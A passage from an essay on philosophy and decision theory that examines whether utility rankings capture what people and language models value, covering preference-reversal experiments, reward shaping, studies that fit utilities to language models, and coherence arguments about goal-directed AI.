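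Two people can rank the same options in the same order for different reasons. Suppose Omar gets a similar offer and also refuses, but only because he would be ashamed if anyone found out. If the billionaire then promises secrecy, Omar accepts and Nora still refuses. Their first choices did not reveal this difference, but a ranking of complete futures would have, because it also covers the futures in which nobody finds out. The example therefore counts against any short record of preferences but not against a complete one.

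Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer this in part by pointing out that a list of comparisons between whole histories of the universe would be enormously long and give little or no guidance in a new situation. A utility function with no restrictions on its form doesn't help either, because it can fit any behaviour. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, we can explain this by giving a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases, but we learn nothing about what she likes. To predict what she will do next, we need some idea of why she did what she did.

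### What to record instead of preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, extend the criticism to markets, companies and governments. They argue that preferences mix values with everything else that affects choice, such as impulse, addiction and social pressure. When someone puts her career before her friends, the preference looks the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists can leave out choices made under addiction, or correct for false beliefs, but deciding which choices to leave out requires a prior judgment about what is good for people.

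Their other main complaint is that an ordering leaves out justification. An ordering can't easily show that someone values honesty because it enables trust, family as part of a flourishing life, or health in order to be there for her children. The last example doesn't count against expected utility theory, which represents "in order to" by the probabilities that connect health with later events. The other two are better examples, since "because" and "as part of" can express non-causal relations between values.

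Edelman and colleagues also find it inadequate to write values down in ordinary language, because the same words can support conflicting actions. If a student asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the underlying ideas. They instead propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and show how values support one another, without specifying which values anyone should hold.

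One existing method, by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, treats a value as something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how a chatbot should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interview is meant to bring out what they would look for in a good answer, such as compassion, rather than a vote or a slogan. In Nora's case, it might record that she asks herself whether Eve can still rely on her. That would explain more than her preference alone, but it would not show how much money, if any, could outweigh this concern. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

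*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI alignment researchers understand human values. Of the 94 papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximization. The reviewers classed 66% of the accounts of values as thin and 3% as thick. They had selected papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training AI on human feedback, so a high figure for preferences is to be expected. The thin and thick figures are shaky because annotators agreed on that question only 53% of the time, compared with about 85% for the question about preferences.

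As an alternative, Smart and colleagues outline theories from anthropology that locate values in particular societies. The anthropologist David Graeber suggested that value is the way people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in some socially recognized form. On this view, we would try to understand Nora's refusal by asking what friendship and money mean where she lives. Smart and colleagues also charge that economic theory assumes people are entirely self-interested, but the VNM conditions don't assume this.

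### Choosing one bet and asking more for the other

Experiments also suggest that people construct preferences while choosing. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. One bet in each pair was fairly safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each.

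Someone with a single ranking of bets and sums of money should set a higher selling price on the bet she prefers. But 127 of the students (73%) set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They had rated their preferences in these pairs as strong as in the pairs where their choices and prices agreed, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with buying prices, and then with 14 students who played the bets for money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) reports another version at a Las Vegas casino, where 44 people gambled with their own money. The middle column below gives the share of safe-bet choices after which the person priced the long shot higher. The last column gives the share of long-shot choices after which the person priced the safe bet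 higher.

| Experiment | Chose safe bet, priced long shot higher | Chose long shot, priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 81% | 10% |

If people had merely been careless, the two columns should have been more alike. The casino players also faced pairs of bets that would lose money on average. When they had chosen the long shot from one of these pairs, they later offered more to get rid of it than to get rid of the safe bet 76% of the time. Enjoying gambling could have led players to set high prices on bets they wanted to keep, but it would have lowered their offers to get rid of bets.

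Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The experiment with buying prices supports this. Across its 49 pairs of bets, differences in the possible winnings affected only the prices, and differences in the possible losses affected only the choices.

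These results are awkward for measuring utility by finding a sure thing that a person considers as good as a gamble. One student whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but he priced the safe bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Utilities based on his prices would rank the long shot higher, contrary to his choices.

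Economists at first doubted the experiments. In 1979 David Grether and Charles Plott ran their own, with controls designed to eliminate the effect, and still found it. Others suggested that the participants had settled preferences that expected utility theory excludes. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden showed how the preferences could be circular. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra pointed out that the procedure meant to elicit people's true prices may fail if their preferences violate independence.

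In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman found a way to separate some of these explanations. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. We then ask her to choose between $5 and each bet. If she takes the $5 over the long shot, her price for the long shot was too high. If she prefers the long shot to $5 and $5 to the safe bet, her choices are circular. The researchers found that about a tenth of the reversals came from circular choices and most from overpricing the long shot.

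A defender of rankings can conclude that people have a ranking, that their choices reveal it, and that they are bad at naming prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic's casino paper suggests that people's methods of judgment may do an injustice to an "underlying system of values". But the defender is trusting choices more than prices, and the choices also depended on which features of the bets people noticed. The experiments make it hard to believe that people base their answers on a ranking they already have. They are weaker evidence about Nora and Eve, because people have far less reason to form a settled view about two similar bets than about a close friend.

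### Whether desires or comparisons come first

If people construct preferences, they might build them from desires, each with its own strength. On this view, Nora wants both to keep Eve's friendship and to have the million dollars, and she prefers the friendship because that desire is stronger. Alternatively, the comparison may be the basic mental state, and the strength of a desire may only summarize many comparisons. Schulz (2015), in *Preferences vs. Desires*, argues that two promising ways to decide between these views don't work.

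One argument for putting preferences before desires is that rational choice theory usually starts from preferences. But the VNM theorem lets us go from preferences to utilities or back again, so the theory's starting point is little evidence of which comes first in the mind. An argument for putting desires first is that they are more efficient, since ten options need only ten strengths of desire but form 45 pairs. But a person doesn't need to store a preference for every pair. She could simply keep the ten options in order, or form only the comparisons she needs.

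Schulz favours comparisons because they make some observed patterns of choice easier to explain. Circular choices could be one example. If Nora always chose whatever she desired most strongly, she could not choose A over B, B over C and C over A unless the strengths of her desires changed along the way. If each comparison is a separate state, she can make all three choices without any change in those states.

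This would count against the idea that every preference comes from weighing separate desires. It is a weaker objection to the claim that preferences come from reasons, because a reason can apply directly to a comparison. For example, "It would be disloyal to take the money" is a reason for Nora to prefer refusing, even if she has no particular strength of desire for either option.

### All motives meet in one choice

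A defender of rankings can accept that Nora loves Eve, respects her, thinks in thick concepts and works out her preferences as she goes. But Nora still has to give the billionaire an answer. If she also needs the money for her father's medical treatment, she has to weigh her loyalty to Eve against her love for her father, however different they are. The ranking records the results of such comparisons without replacing her reasons, just as a verdict doesn't replace the evidence. Even Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model produces an ordering before the decision, where it can.

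Loyalty does not require Nora to refuse to compare the friendship with the money. Chang separates whether being a friend requires turning down the money from whether the two are comparable. Nora might turn down the money at once because she thinks the friendship is obviously better.

This reply seems to refute the claim that having many kinds of values rules out having a ranking, but it doesn't show that a ranking exists. Nora may make a comparison each time she has to choose, but these comparisons need not all fit into one ranking. Each student in the experiments also chose a bet and named a price, and the answers often conflicted.

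Suppose that Nora's comparisons do fit together, and that everyone agrees the ranking only summarizes her reasons. People can still disagree about whether the ranking or the reasons should prevail when they conflict. If she discovers that, according to her ranking, she would sell Eve's friendship for two million dollars, she may conclude that she is less loyal than she thought, or that the ranking is mistaken and should change. For Anderson, a preference must be supported by reasons that make sense of it. Nora can use the VNM conditions only to check whether her preferences are consistent, and both the old ranking and the new one may be. Edelman and colleagues raise the same problem for whole societies. When people who had accepted slavery came to reject it, one set of preferences replaced another, and nothing in either ordering explains why this was progress.

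A summary of choices also may not cover all of valuing. If Eve dies, Nora will grieve, though she may have nothing left to choose. Someone else could rank the same futures in the same order and feel nothing. A defender might include the grief in the description of each future, and Nora may prefer the futures in which she mourns Eve to those in which she doesn't care. But preferring to grieve is different from grieving, and if Anderson is right, grief is part of loving someone. The defender can fairly answer that expected utility theory was only about choice, but this gives up the claim that the ranking includes everything Nora values for its own sake.

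## Whether a ranking can show what is wanted for its own sake

If we leave Nora's grief aside and look only at her choices, her ranking of complete futures would still reflect her ends somehow, and we might hope to infer from it which parts of a future she wants for their own sake. The obvious method is to ask her. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes a passage in which David Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy, and he wants health because sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume concludes that avoiding pain is an ultimate end.

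A ranking contains the man's preferences without his explanations, and the same preferences sometimes fit several sets of ends.

### Exercise and health

Suppose every future Ruth considers contains either both exercise and health or neither, and she prefers the futures with both. She may want only the health for its own sake, only the exercise, or both equally. The first two rows of the table are the same whichever of these is true.

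| Future | Only health is an end | Only exercise is an end | Both are, equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise and health | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Health without exercise | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both columns give the same VNM utilities to those two futures, and therefore to every gamble between them, so offering Ruth more of these gambles would not show which column describes her. The columns differ in the third row, where someone has invented a pill that keeps people healthy without exercise.

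Suppose Ruth finds the pill exactly as good as an even chance of the other two futures, which gives it a utility of 1/2. That fits the last column, but it also fits someone for whom health alone is worth 1/2, exercise alone is worth nothing, and health earned by exercising is worth another 1/2. Ruth's utility for a fourth future, in which she exercises and is ill anyway, would distinguish the two cases. It would be 1/2 if exercise is an end by itself and 0 if it matters only in combination with health.

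We can only separate things we have thought of. Perhaps Ruth likes the pill because she hates pain, like Hume's man, and health has always meant less pain. To find out, we would have to ask her about painless illnesses.

A rich enough ranking would still show much of what a person wants for its own sake. Suppose two complete futures are identical except that Ruth exercises in one of them, and she prefers that one. Nothing comes after a complete future, so she can't prefer it for what the exercise leads to. In Moore's test we imagine a thing existing alone, whereas this comparison keeps the rest of the world in place, so it also works for things that are good only in combination with others. But such pairs are hard to find, because exercising also changes a person's heart, her muscles and what else she does that afternoon.

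### When two things cannot come apart

A pill that replaces exercise may be biologically impossible. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent need not rank anything she is certain won't happen. If Ruth became certain that no such pill could exist, her ranking might no longer contain the one future that separated exercise from health. It would be strange if that certainty changed what she wanted for its own sake, so it seems better to let her rank any future she can imagine. The VNM theorem allows this, because the list of outcomes can include anything. But Ruth may make up her answer about an impossible future on the spot, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic's students seem to have made up their selling prices.

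Even imagined futures can't always separate two ends. Suppose Dina and Carl are the only candidates for mayor, and one of them must win. One voter wants Dina to win, and another wants Carl to lose. No possible future contains one of these results without the other, so a ranking of the results can't separate the two voters' ends. Other futures give some evidence. If the second voter would be just as pleased to see Carl lose to someone else next year, he probably has something against Carl. But he could dislike Carl and also want Dina in office this time. To use his preference about next year's election as evidence of what he wants in this one, we have to assume that his reasons are the same in both.

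If valuing consists only of having preferences, two voters who rank every future alike must want the same things. That is hard to believe if one mainly wants Dina in office and the other mainly wants Carl out, since they would answer Hume's questions differently. But this difference would never affect a choice between futures, so a theory meant only to guide or predict choices loses nothing by ignoring it.

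### What beliefs can add

De Font-Reaulx complains that a utility function can't record that someone values one thing for the sake of another. In his example, Miriam values being vaccinated against flu because she values not having flu.

He proposes splitting a thing's value into basic value and instrumental value. Suppose flu is worth −10 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 0.4 to 0.1. Her expected value is then −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so being vaccinated has an instrumental value of 3. If she values being vaccinated at 3 in total, all of that value is instrumental. If she values it at 5, the other 2 must be basic value, which it has for its own sake.

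The subtraction works only if we know what Miriam believes. Someone who thinks vaccines do nothing but likes being a vaccinated person could also value the vaccination at 3. We can tell the two apart if they both learn that this year's vaccine doesn't match the virus, because Miriam's value falls to 0 and the other person's stays at 3.

The complaint is fair if the theory offers only a list of utilities for things like "vaccinated" and "no flu". But expected utility theory also includes probabilities, which represent the "because" here as they did for the parent who values health in order to be there for her children. De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with computer programs that infer what people want from what they do. Such a program might infer from Miriam's injection that being vaccinated is itself rewarding.

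### Moving a reward along a path

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where reward is a number credited at each step. Many different assignments of reward to steps are compatible with the same ranking of complete paths, so the ranking doesn't determine the rewards, even though they seem the natural place to look for the program's ends.

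Suppose a program starts in a room where it can pick up a key that opens a door. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the door and nothing for leaving by an exit, with or without the key. Now suppose it instead gets 4 when it picks up the key and 6 when it reaches the door, but loses the 4 if it takes the key and leaves by the exit.

| Path | Reward only at the door | 4 moved to the key | All of it moved |
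|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then door | 0 + 10 = 10 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Key, then exit | 0 + 0 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| Straight to the exit | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The middle column has the same totals as the first. In the last column every total is lower by 10, so the ranking is still the same, even though reaching the door earns no reward. One set of rewards seems to describe a program that wants to reach the door, and another seems to describe one that wants to avoid the exit.

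Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved the general result. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states where a path ends. Whenever the program moves from one state to the next, add the potential of the new state to its reward and subtract the potential of the old one. Over a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the additions come to

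[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The last potential is 0, so the total for every complete path from the same start changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Averages over paths change by that amount too, so the best plan stays the best even when chance affects what happens. In the middle column, the key has a potential of 4 and everything else has 0. In the last column, the start and the key both have 10.

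Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards exponentially, by a factor γ per step. The added reward is then γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), and the potentials cancel as before. With γ = 0.9, the 10 at the door is worth 9 at the start, because it comes one step later. If the key has a potential of 4, picking it up earns 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the door earns 10 − 4 = 6, which is worth 5.4 at the start, so the total is still 9. On a path that never ends, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero.

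Programmers use this to give a learner early encouragement, but they must also take it back. If picking up the key earned 4 points and putting it down lost none, the program could collect 4 points over and over by picking it up and dropping it. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known faults in earlier schemes to rewards that didn't come from a potential. They also proved that, unless we know more about the environment, no other kind of change is safe except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number.

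Giving a learner extra rewards can have the same effect as changing its initial beliefs. Many learning programs continually update estimates of how much reward will follow from each action in each state. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the extra rewards with one that doesn't, but whose initial estimates are raised or lowered by the potentials. The two make the same updates throughout their learning, and for a broad class of ways of choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. So the 4 for picking up the key may represent a reward or an initial guess that having the key is worth 4.

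Real ends are not as easy to move around. A collector who wants keys for their own sake would rather leave with the key than without it. In the middle column those two paths tie, because the program has to subtract the 4 it credited for the key. Crediting the key therefore didn't make it an end in the sense that matters for the ranking, and the ranking can show a difference between the collector and someone who only wants to open the door. It fails to show one only if everyone who picks up the key goes on to the door, which is the same problem as with exercise and health.

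The theorem shows that step-by-step rewards are not a list of what someone wants for its own sake. It is also possible that someone feels delight on finding the key and equally strong disappointment on leaving with it unused, and cares about both feelings for their own sake. If the two feelings cancel exactly, she ranks the paths just as a person without them does. This would be an unlikely coincidence, but no ranking of these paths could rule it out.

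A program's choices can reveal even less about its rewards than its ranking of paths does. Suppose a coin toss behind the door always decides whether the program gets a red ticket or a blue one. Rewards of 10 for red and 0 for blue have the same average as 5 for each, so the program acts the same way in both cases, but it ranks a path with a red ticket above the same path with a blue one only in the first case. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study such ambiguities in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They point out that an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result for the purpose at hand. Here, the ambiguity is harmless until the program can choose the colour of its ticket. A VNM ranking would reveal the difference even before then, because it includes the option of a red ticket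 for certain, which this environment never offers.

### Asking people to rank their values

With people, we can go back to asking them what they value. The psychologist Milton Rokeach built the division between terminal and instrumental values into the survey he described in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973). He gave respondents two alphabetical lists of 18 values, one of desirable states such as freedom, happiness and a world at peace, which he called terminal, and one of ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious or polite, which he called instrumental. Respondents ranked the values on each list by their importance to them as guiding principles in their lives. One version printed the values on gummed labels that people could rearrange until they were satisfied.

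Rokeach's survey doesn't test what people want for its own sake, even though it labels its two lists of values "terminal" and "instrumental". Rokeach decided in advance which list each value belonged to, and respondents ranked each list separately. Someone who put honesty first might think it good in itself, or might value it because it helps them keep their friends.

Shalom Schwartz tested whether the division between terminal and instrumental values shows up in people's ratings. His *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992) reported on samples from 20 countries in which people rated the importance of 56 values, again split into a terminal and an instrumental list. He mapped the values, placing two close together if people who rated one highly also tended to rate the other highly. His earlier study with Wolfgang Bilsky, in Israel and Germany, had found terminal and instrumental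 values in different regions of such a map. In the larger study, values grouped mainly by the motive they expressed. Freedom and creativity, from the terminal list, lay near being independent and curious, from the instrumental list. Schwartz concluded that the division had little importance for how people's values are organized.

This counts against Rokeach's lists more than against the idea of ends and means. Exercise and health would presumably also lie close together on such a map, because people who care about one tend to care about the other, but this wouldn't show which of them anyone wanted for the sake of the other.

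Ranking abstract values also differs from ranking futures, because the values don't specify amounts. A woman may rank family security above a world at peace and still prefer a future in which a war ends and her family has slightly less in savings. Her ranking of the values doesn't determine how she would rank futures, let alone gambles between them.

### Fitting utilities to language models

Checking a ranking of hundreds of outcomes takes thousands of comparisons. Few people would sit through them, but a large language model will answer them all. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, on 500 outcomes ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to reply "A" or "B". The researchers asked repeatedly and swapped the order of the options.

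They then represented each outcome's utility by a bell curve. The further apart two means are, relative to the spreads, the more reliably the model should choose the outcome with the higher mean. These curves fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones, and the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Larger models' utilities for gambles also came closer to the average utility of the prizes, as expected utility theory requires. Rewording the questions or translating them into six other languages changed the fitted utilities little in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the two models the researchers checked.

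These rankings mix ends with means because the outcomes are short statements, not complete futures. A model might rank a gift of $500,000 highly because of what the money can buy. Mazeika and colleagues therefore wrote 20 two-step processes, each with two starting states and two final states. One starting state might lead to the good final state with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.2. If a model gives the good final state a utility of 1 and the bad one a utility of 0, and values the starting states only as means, the starting states should have utilities of 0.7 and 0.2. The researchers found the values for the final states that best reproduced all four utilities and measured the remaining error, which was much smaller for larger models.

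Any method that chooses the best-fitting values will fit to some extent, so the study included a control. The researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that, for example, working hard for a promotion made it less likely. The errors were much higher, so the models' utilities follow the way events really tend to lead to one another.

These results don't establish that the models value hard work as a means. A model that liked hard work for its own sake, by the right amount, would produce the same four numbers and also pass the control. Twenty such coincidences would be surprising, except that people tend to write approvingly about whatever usually turns out well, and a model could have picked up their approval without reasoning about consequences. New information would make a better test, as it did for Miriam. We could tell the model that a certain firm never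 promotes anyone for hard work, and see whether it still prefers working hard there.

### How stable the fitted preferences are

The study's best-known results were exchange rates. GPT-4o's choices suggested that it would trade about 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison, so no country ranked above another.

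Mazeika and colleagues partly answered this kind of worry. A model without a clear preference often picks the same letter whichever order the options come in, so averaging over both orders gives an even split. Forced choices can therefore register indifference. But GPT-4o's answers on the four-point scale didn't even out, although Khan and colleagues also asked about each pair in both directions. Perhaps the model slightly favours some countries but doesn't act on this when it can avoid choosing. Even so, a preference that disappears when "no preference" is available seems a poor basis for an exchange rate of 10 to 1.

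The problem extends beyond one model and one topic. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models, asked directly about their preferences and allowed to answer that they had none or that it depended, gave one of those answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "It depends" is often a sensible answer to a moral question and differs from indifference, but neither answer gives us a ranking.

In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. They discarded any set whose order was open to doubt and kept 100, which they call ladders. They compared every version with the same 30 other statements. If a model prefers an outcome to some statement, it should also prefer a better version of that outcome to the same statement. Otherwise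 its preferences form a cycle.

The full order held in an average of 59.5% of cases across 16 model configurations, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%. But when the researchers asked the models to compare two versions on the same ladder directly, the models agreed with the intended order about 97% of the time. They could tell which version was better but didn't always treat it as better when comparing it with something else. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent, contrary to the earlier study. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4, from 25.3% to 58.2% in the smallest.

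The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere along the seven versions counts as a failure. Most win rates still rose overall along the ladder. A simple statistical model that used position on the ladder also predicted unseen choices well, even for models whose order often failed, so a good fit doesn't rule out frequent reversals.

Risky choices show a similar mixture. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments with different average returns and risks. No model favoured an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and most rarely showed circular preferences. But when both options were the same investment, nine of the models picked one label at least 95% of the time. This is harmless in itself, since the options were identical. A more serious problem is that adding a third investment, worse than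 both of the others, changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. Methods like these use such odds to infer the size of a utility gap. If an irrelevant option can shift the odds, the inferred sizes may be unreliable even where the order is fairly secure, and averaging utility over a gamble's outcomes requires the sizes.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, and here too those that reasoned first complied more often. Inducing an emotion such as fear made one of these models slightly less consistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) finds that when models estimate somebody else's preferences from a description, no single stable utility function reproduces their numerical judgments about items with prices.

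### Preferences that do not motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) studied models whose choices fit one ranking very well. They fitted utilities for seven models in four areas, including countries and political policies, and these predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, framed as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom.

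A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had offered. Where the judges had a preference, they chose the entry written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models writing the entries could have done better, because simply telling them to try hard produced the better entry 76.8% of the time. They also didn't ignore the sponsor completely. When winning would fund something obviously harmful, the judges preferred the sponsored entry to one written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

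The models may not have believed in the sponsor, or they may have put in the same effort they would for any acceptable cause. Either would explain the result even if the models have preferences. But the result does limit what a good fit can establish. A fit of 94% means that one number for each outcome is enough to predict most answers to questions of that kind, which would be impossible if the answers were random. It doesn't establish that the model would act to bring about the outcomes with higher numbers, as we would expect of an agent that had them as ends.

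Even if the offers had worked, they would not have answered Hume's question. A model that wrote better essays to get a policy funded might want the policy itself or the effects it expected the policy to have. To find out, we would have to offer it the policy without the effects.

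## How much an outcome may include

We can offer someone a policy without its effects only if we treat the policy with its effects and the policy without them as different outcomes. Where we draw such lines also determines whether a person's choices fit a ranking. Suppose a guest is offered a small slice of cake and a medium one, and takes the small slice, but would have taken the medium one if there had also been a large slice. He seems to rank the two slices differently in the two cases, unless we count taking the largest slice on offer as part of the outcome. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that we can't tell whether someone's choices are consistent without looking beyond them, to the person's objectives, values or norms.

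If the outcomes are slices of cake, no utility function fits the guest's choices. He took the small slice over the medium one, so the small slice must have the higher utility, but he also took the medium slice when the small one was available, so it can't. Perhaps he wants as much cake as he can have without taking the largest slice. If an outcome also includes whether his slice was the largest on offer, we can give the slices utilities of 1, 2 and 3 and subtract 5 for taking the largest.

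| Slices on offer | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium | 1 | 2 − 5 = −3 | not on offer |
| All three | 1 | 2 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

He now picks the best outcome each time. "A medium slice, the largest on offer" and "a medium slice, with a larger one left for somebody else" are different outcomes, and he likes only the latter. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats the guest as a maximizer because it lets utility cover everything that motivates a person, not only the goods she ends up with.

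Some reversals of this kind can be explained without new outcomes. In an example that goes back to R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also has frog's legs. He doesn't want frog's legs, but he takes them as a sign that the kitchen is good. Suppose his utility is 5 for chicken, 10 for a well-cooked steak and 0 for a badly cooked one. If the longer menu raises his estimate of the chance of a good steak from 0.3 to 0.8, the expected utility of ordering steak rises from 3 to 8, so he switches from chicken to steak because his beliefs have changed, without any change in his utilities for meals.

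### Outcomes that include how they came about

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen distinguished a culmination outcome, which is only the final result, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes the process that led to it. In one of his examples, a guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host leads him to the most comfortable chair but unwilling to rush to it himself, even though he would end up in the same chair either way. Sen also pointed out that someone who fasts may eat as little as someone who starves, but fasting requires having the option to eat.

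The path to a result can matter in less principled ways too. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, and more or less arbitrarily buys the red one. Someone then offers her £1 to swap, and she refuses. If an outcome includes only the mug and the money, she should accept, because she would get an equally good mug plus £1. Refusing makes sense if the outcome also includes giving up a mug she owns and she dislikes that, whether because it feels like a loss or because she has come to think of the mug as part of herself.

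An outcome can also include whether someone keeps a promise. Suppose Ada promised last week to water a neighbour's plants. If someone else waters them instead, the plants do just as well, but Ada has broken her promise. Although a complete future starts now, its description can refer to the past, as it did for the man who wanted to be the first king of Antarctica. So "Ada keeps the promise she made last week" can be part of a future that she ranks.

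The VNM theorem does not limit what an outcome may include, so it is a mistake to object, as people commonly do, that its ranking of outcomes leaves out everything except results. The objection is often fair when applied to how people use the theorem, since economists usually take the outcomes to be sums of money or bundles of goods.

### Tossing a coin for the treat

Fairness is harder to handle because it involves chance. Peter Diamond raised the problem in 1967 as an objection to Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism, and Mark Machina illustrated it with a family example in 1989. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright.

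If the outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", both have the same utility, u. The toss then has expected utility u/2 + u/2 = u, the same as giving the treat to either of them directly, so preferring the toss violates independence.

Suppose the outcome also includes how the child got the treat. A treat that the mother hands over is worth 0, and a treat won in a fair toss is worth 1. The toss is now worth 1 whoever wins, so she is right to prefer it. This also resolves Machina's sequel, in which the coin favours Abigail and Benjamin asks for another toss, because his mother preferred a toss to giving Abigail the treat, as she is about to do. She answers that he has had his chance. Her answer is consistent on the fuller description, because "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" already has a utility of 1 and another toss couldn't improve on it.

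The fuller description creates a problem, because the VNM theorem requires preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one that yields "Abigail wins a fair toss" with certainty. A toss that Abigail is certain to win isn't fair. The mother could still rank this outcome as news, if someone told her that Abigail had won a fair toss. But she could never choose it in advance, so we can't find its utility by offering her a choice between it and something else.

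### When any behaviour maximizes something

Politeness and fairness seem reasonable to include, but if outcomes may include anything, every possible behaviour fits some utility function. To construct one, we can list what an agent would do in every situation it could meet, then assign a utility of 1 to each complete history of the world in which it always follows the list, and 0 to every other history. The agent ends up in a history worth 1 however chance events turn out, so no other behaviour could have a higher expected utility.

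In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used a version of this construction against an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, a system much more intelligent than us would avoid choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, so it would maximize expected utility, and therefore it would be dangerous if its goals were even slightly wrong. Shah objects to the last step. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the point with a creature that just twitches. It maximizes expected utility if we assign high utility to exactly those twitches, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. People may well build AI systems that pursue goals, but Shah treats that as a separate argument, which needs evidence about people and not only a theorem.

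AI Impacts accepts the construction but argues that coherence still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. An agent that already has some goals but pursues them inconsistently can gain by becoming more consistent. This seems compatible with Shah's point, since AI Impacts assumes an agent that starts out caring about results.

The construction also weakens the usual defence of transitivity, which is that someone with circular preferences would pay for one swap after another and end up where she began, with less money. That is a pure loss only if she cares about nothing except her money and the things she swaps. If outcomes include the path, she may enjoy the trading itself and think it worth the money. We can call her irrational only if we limit what she may care about. A learning program rewarded only for later results would soon stop making such swaps, but that limit comes from its training,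 not from the theorem.

The theory can still rule out a utility function that fits everything an agent does, because such a function can be wrong about what the agent prefers. Shah observes that most of the VNM conditions concern lotteries, whereas his construction uses only what the agent does. If we could ask about lotteries over histories, the utilities of 1 and 0 would require the twitching creature to be indifferent between a history in which it misses one twitch and one in which it also misses one twitch but the Earth blows up. Few agents with any preferences at all would be indifferent between the two.

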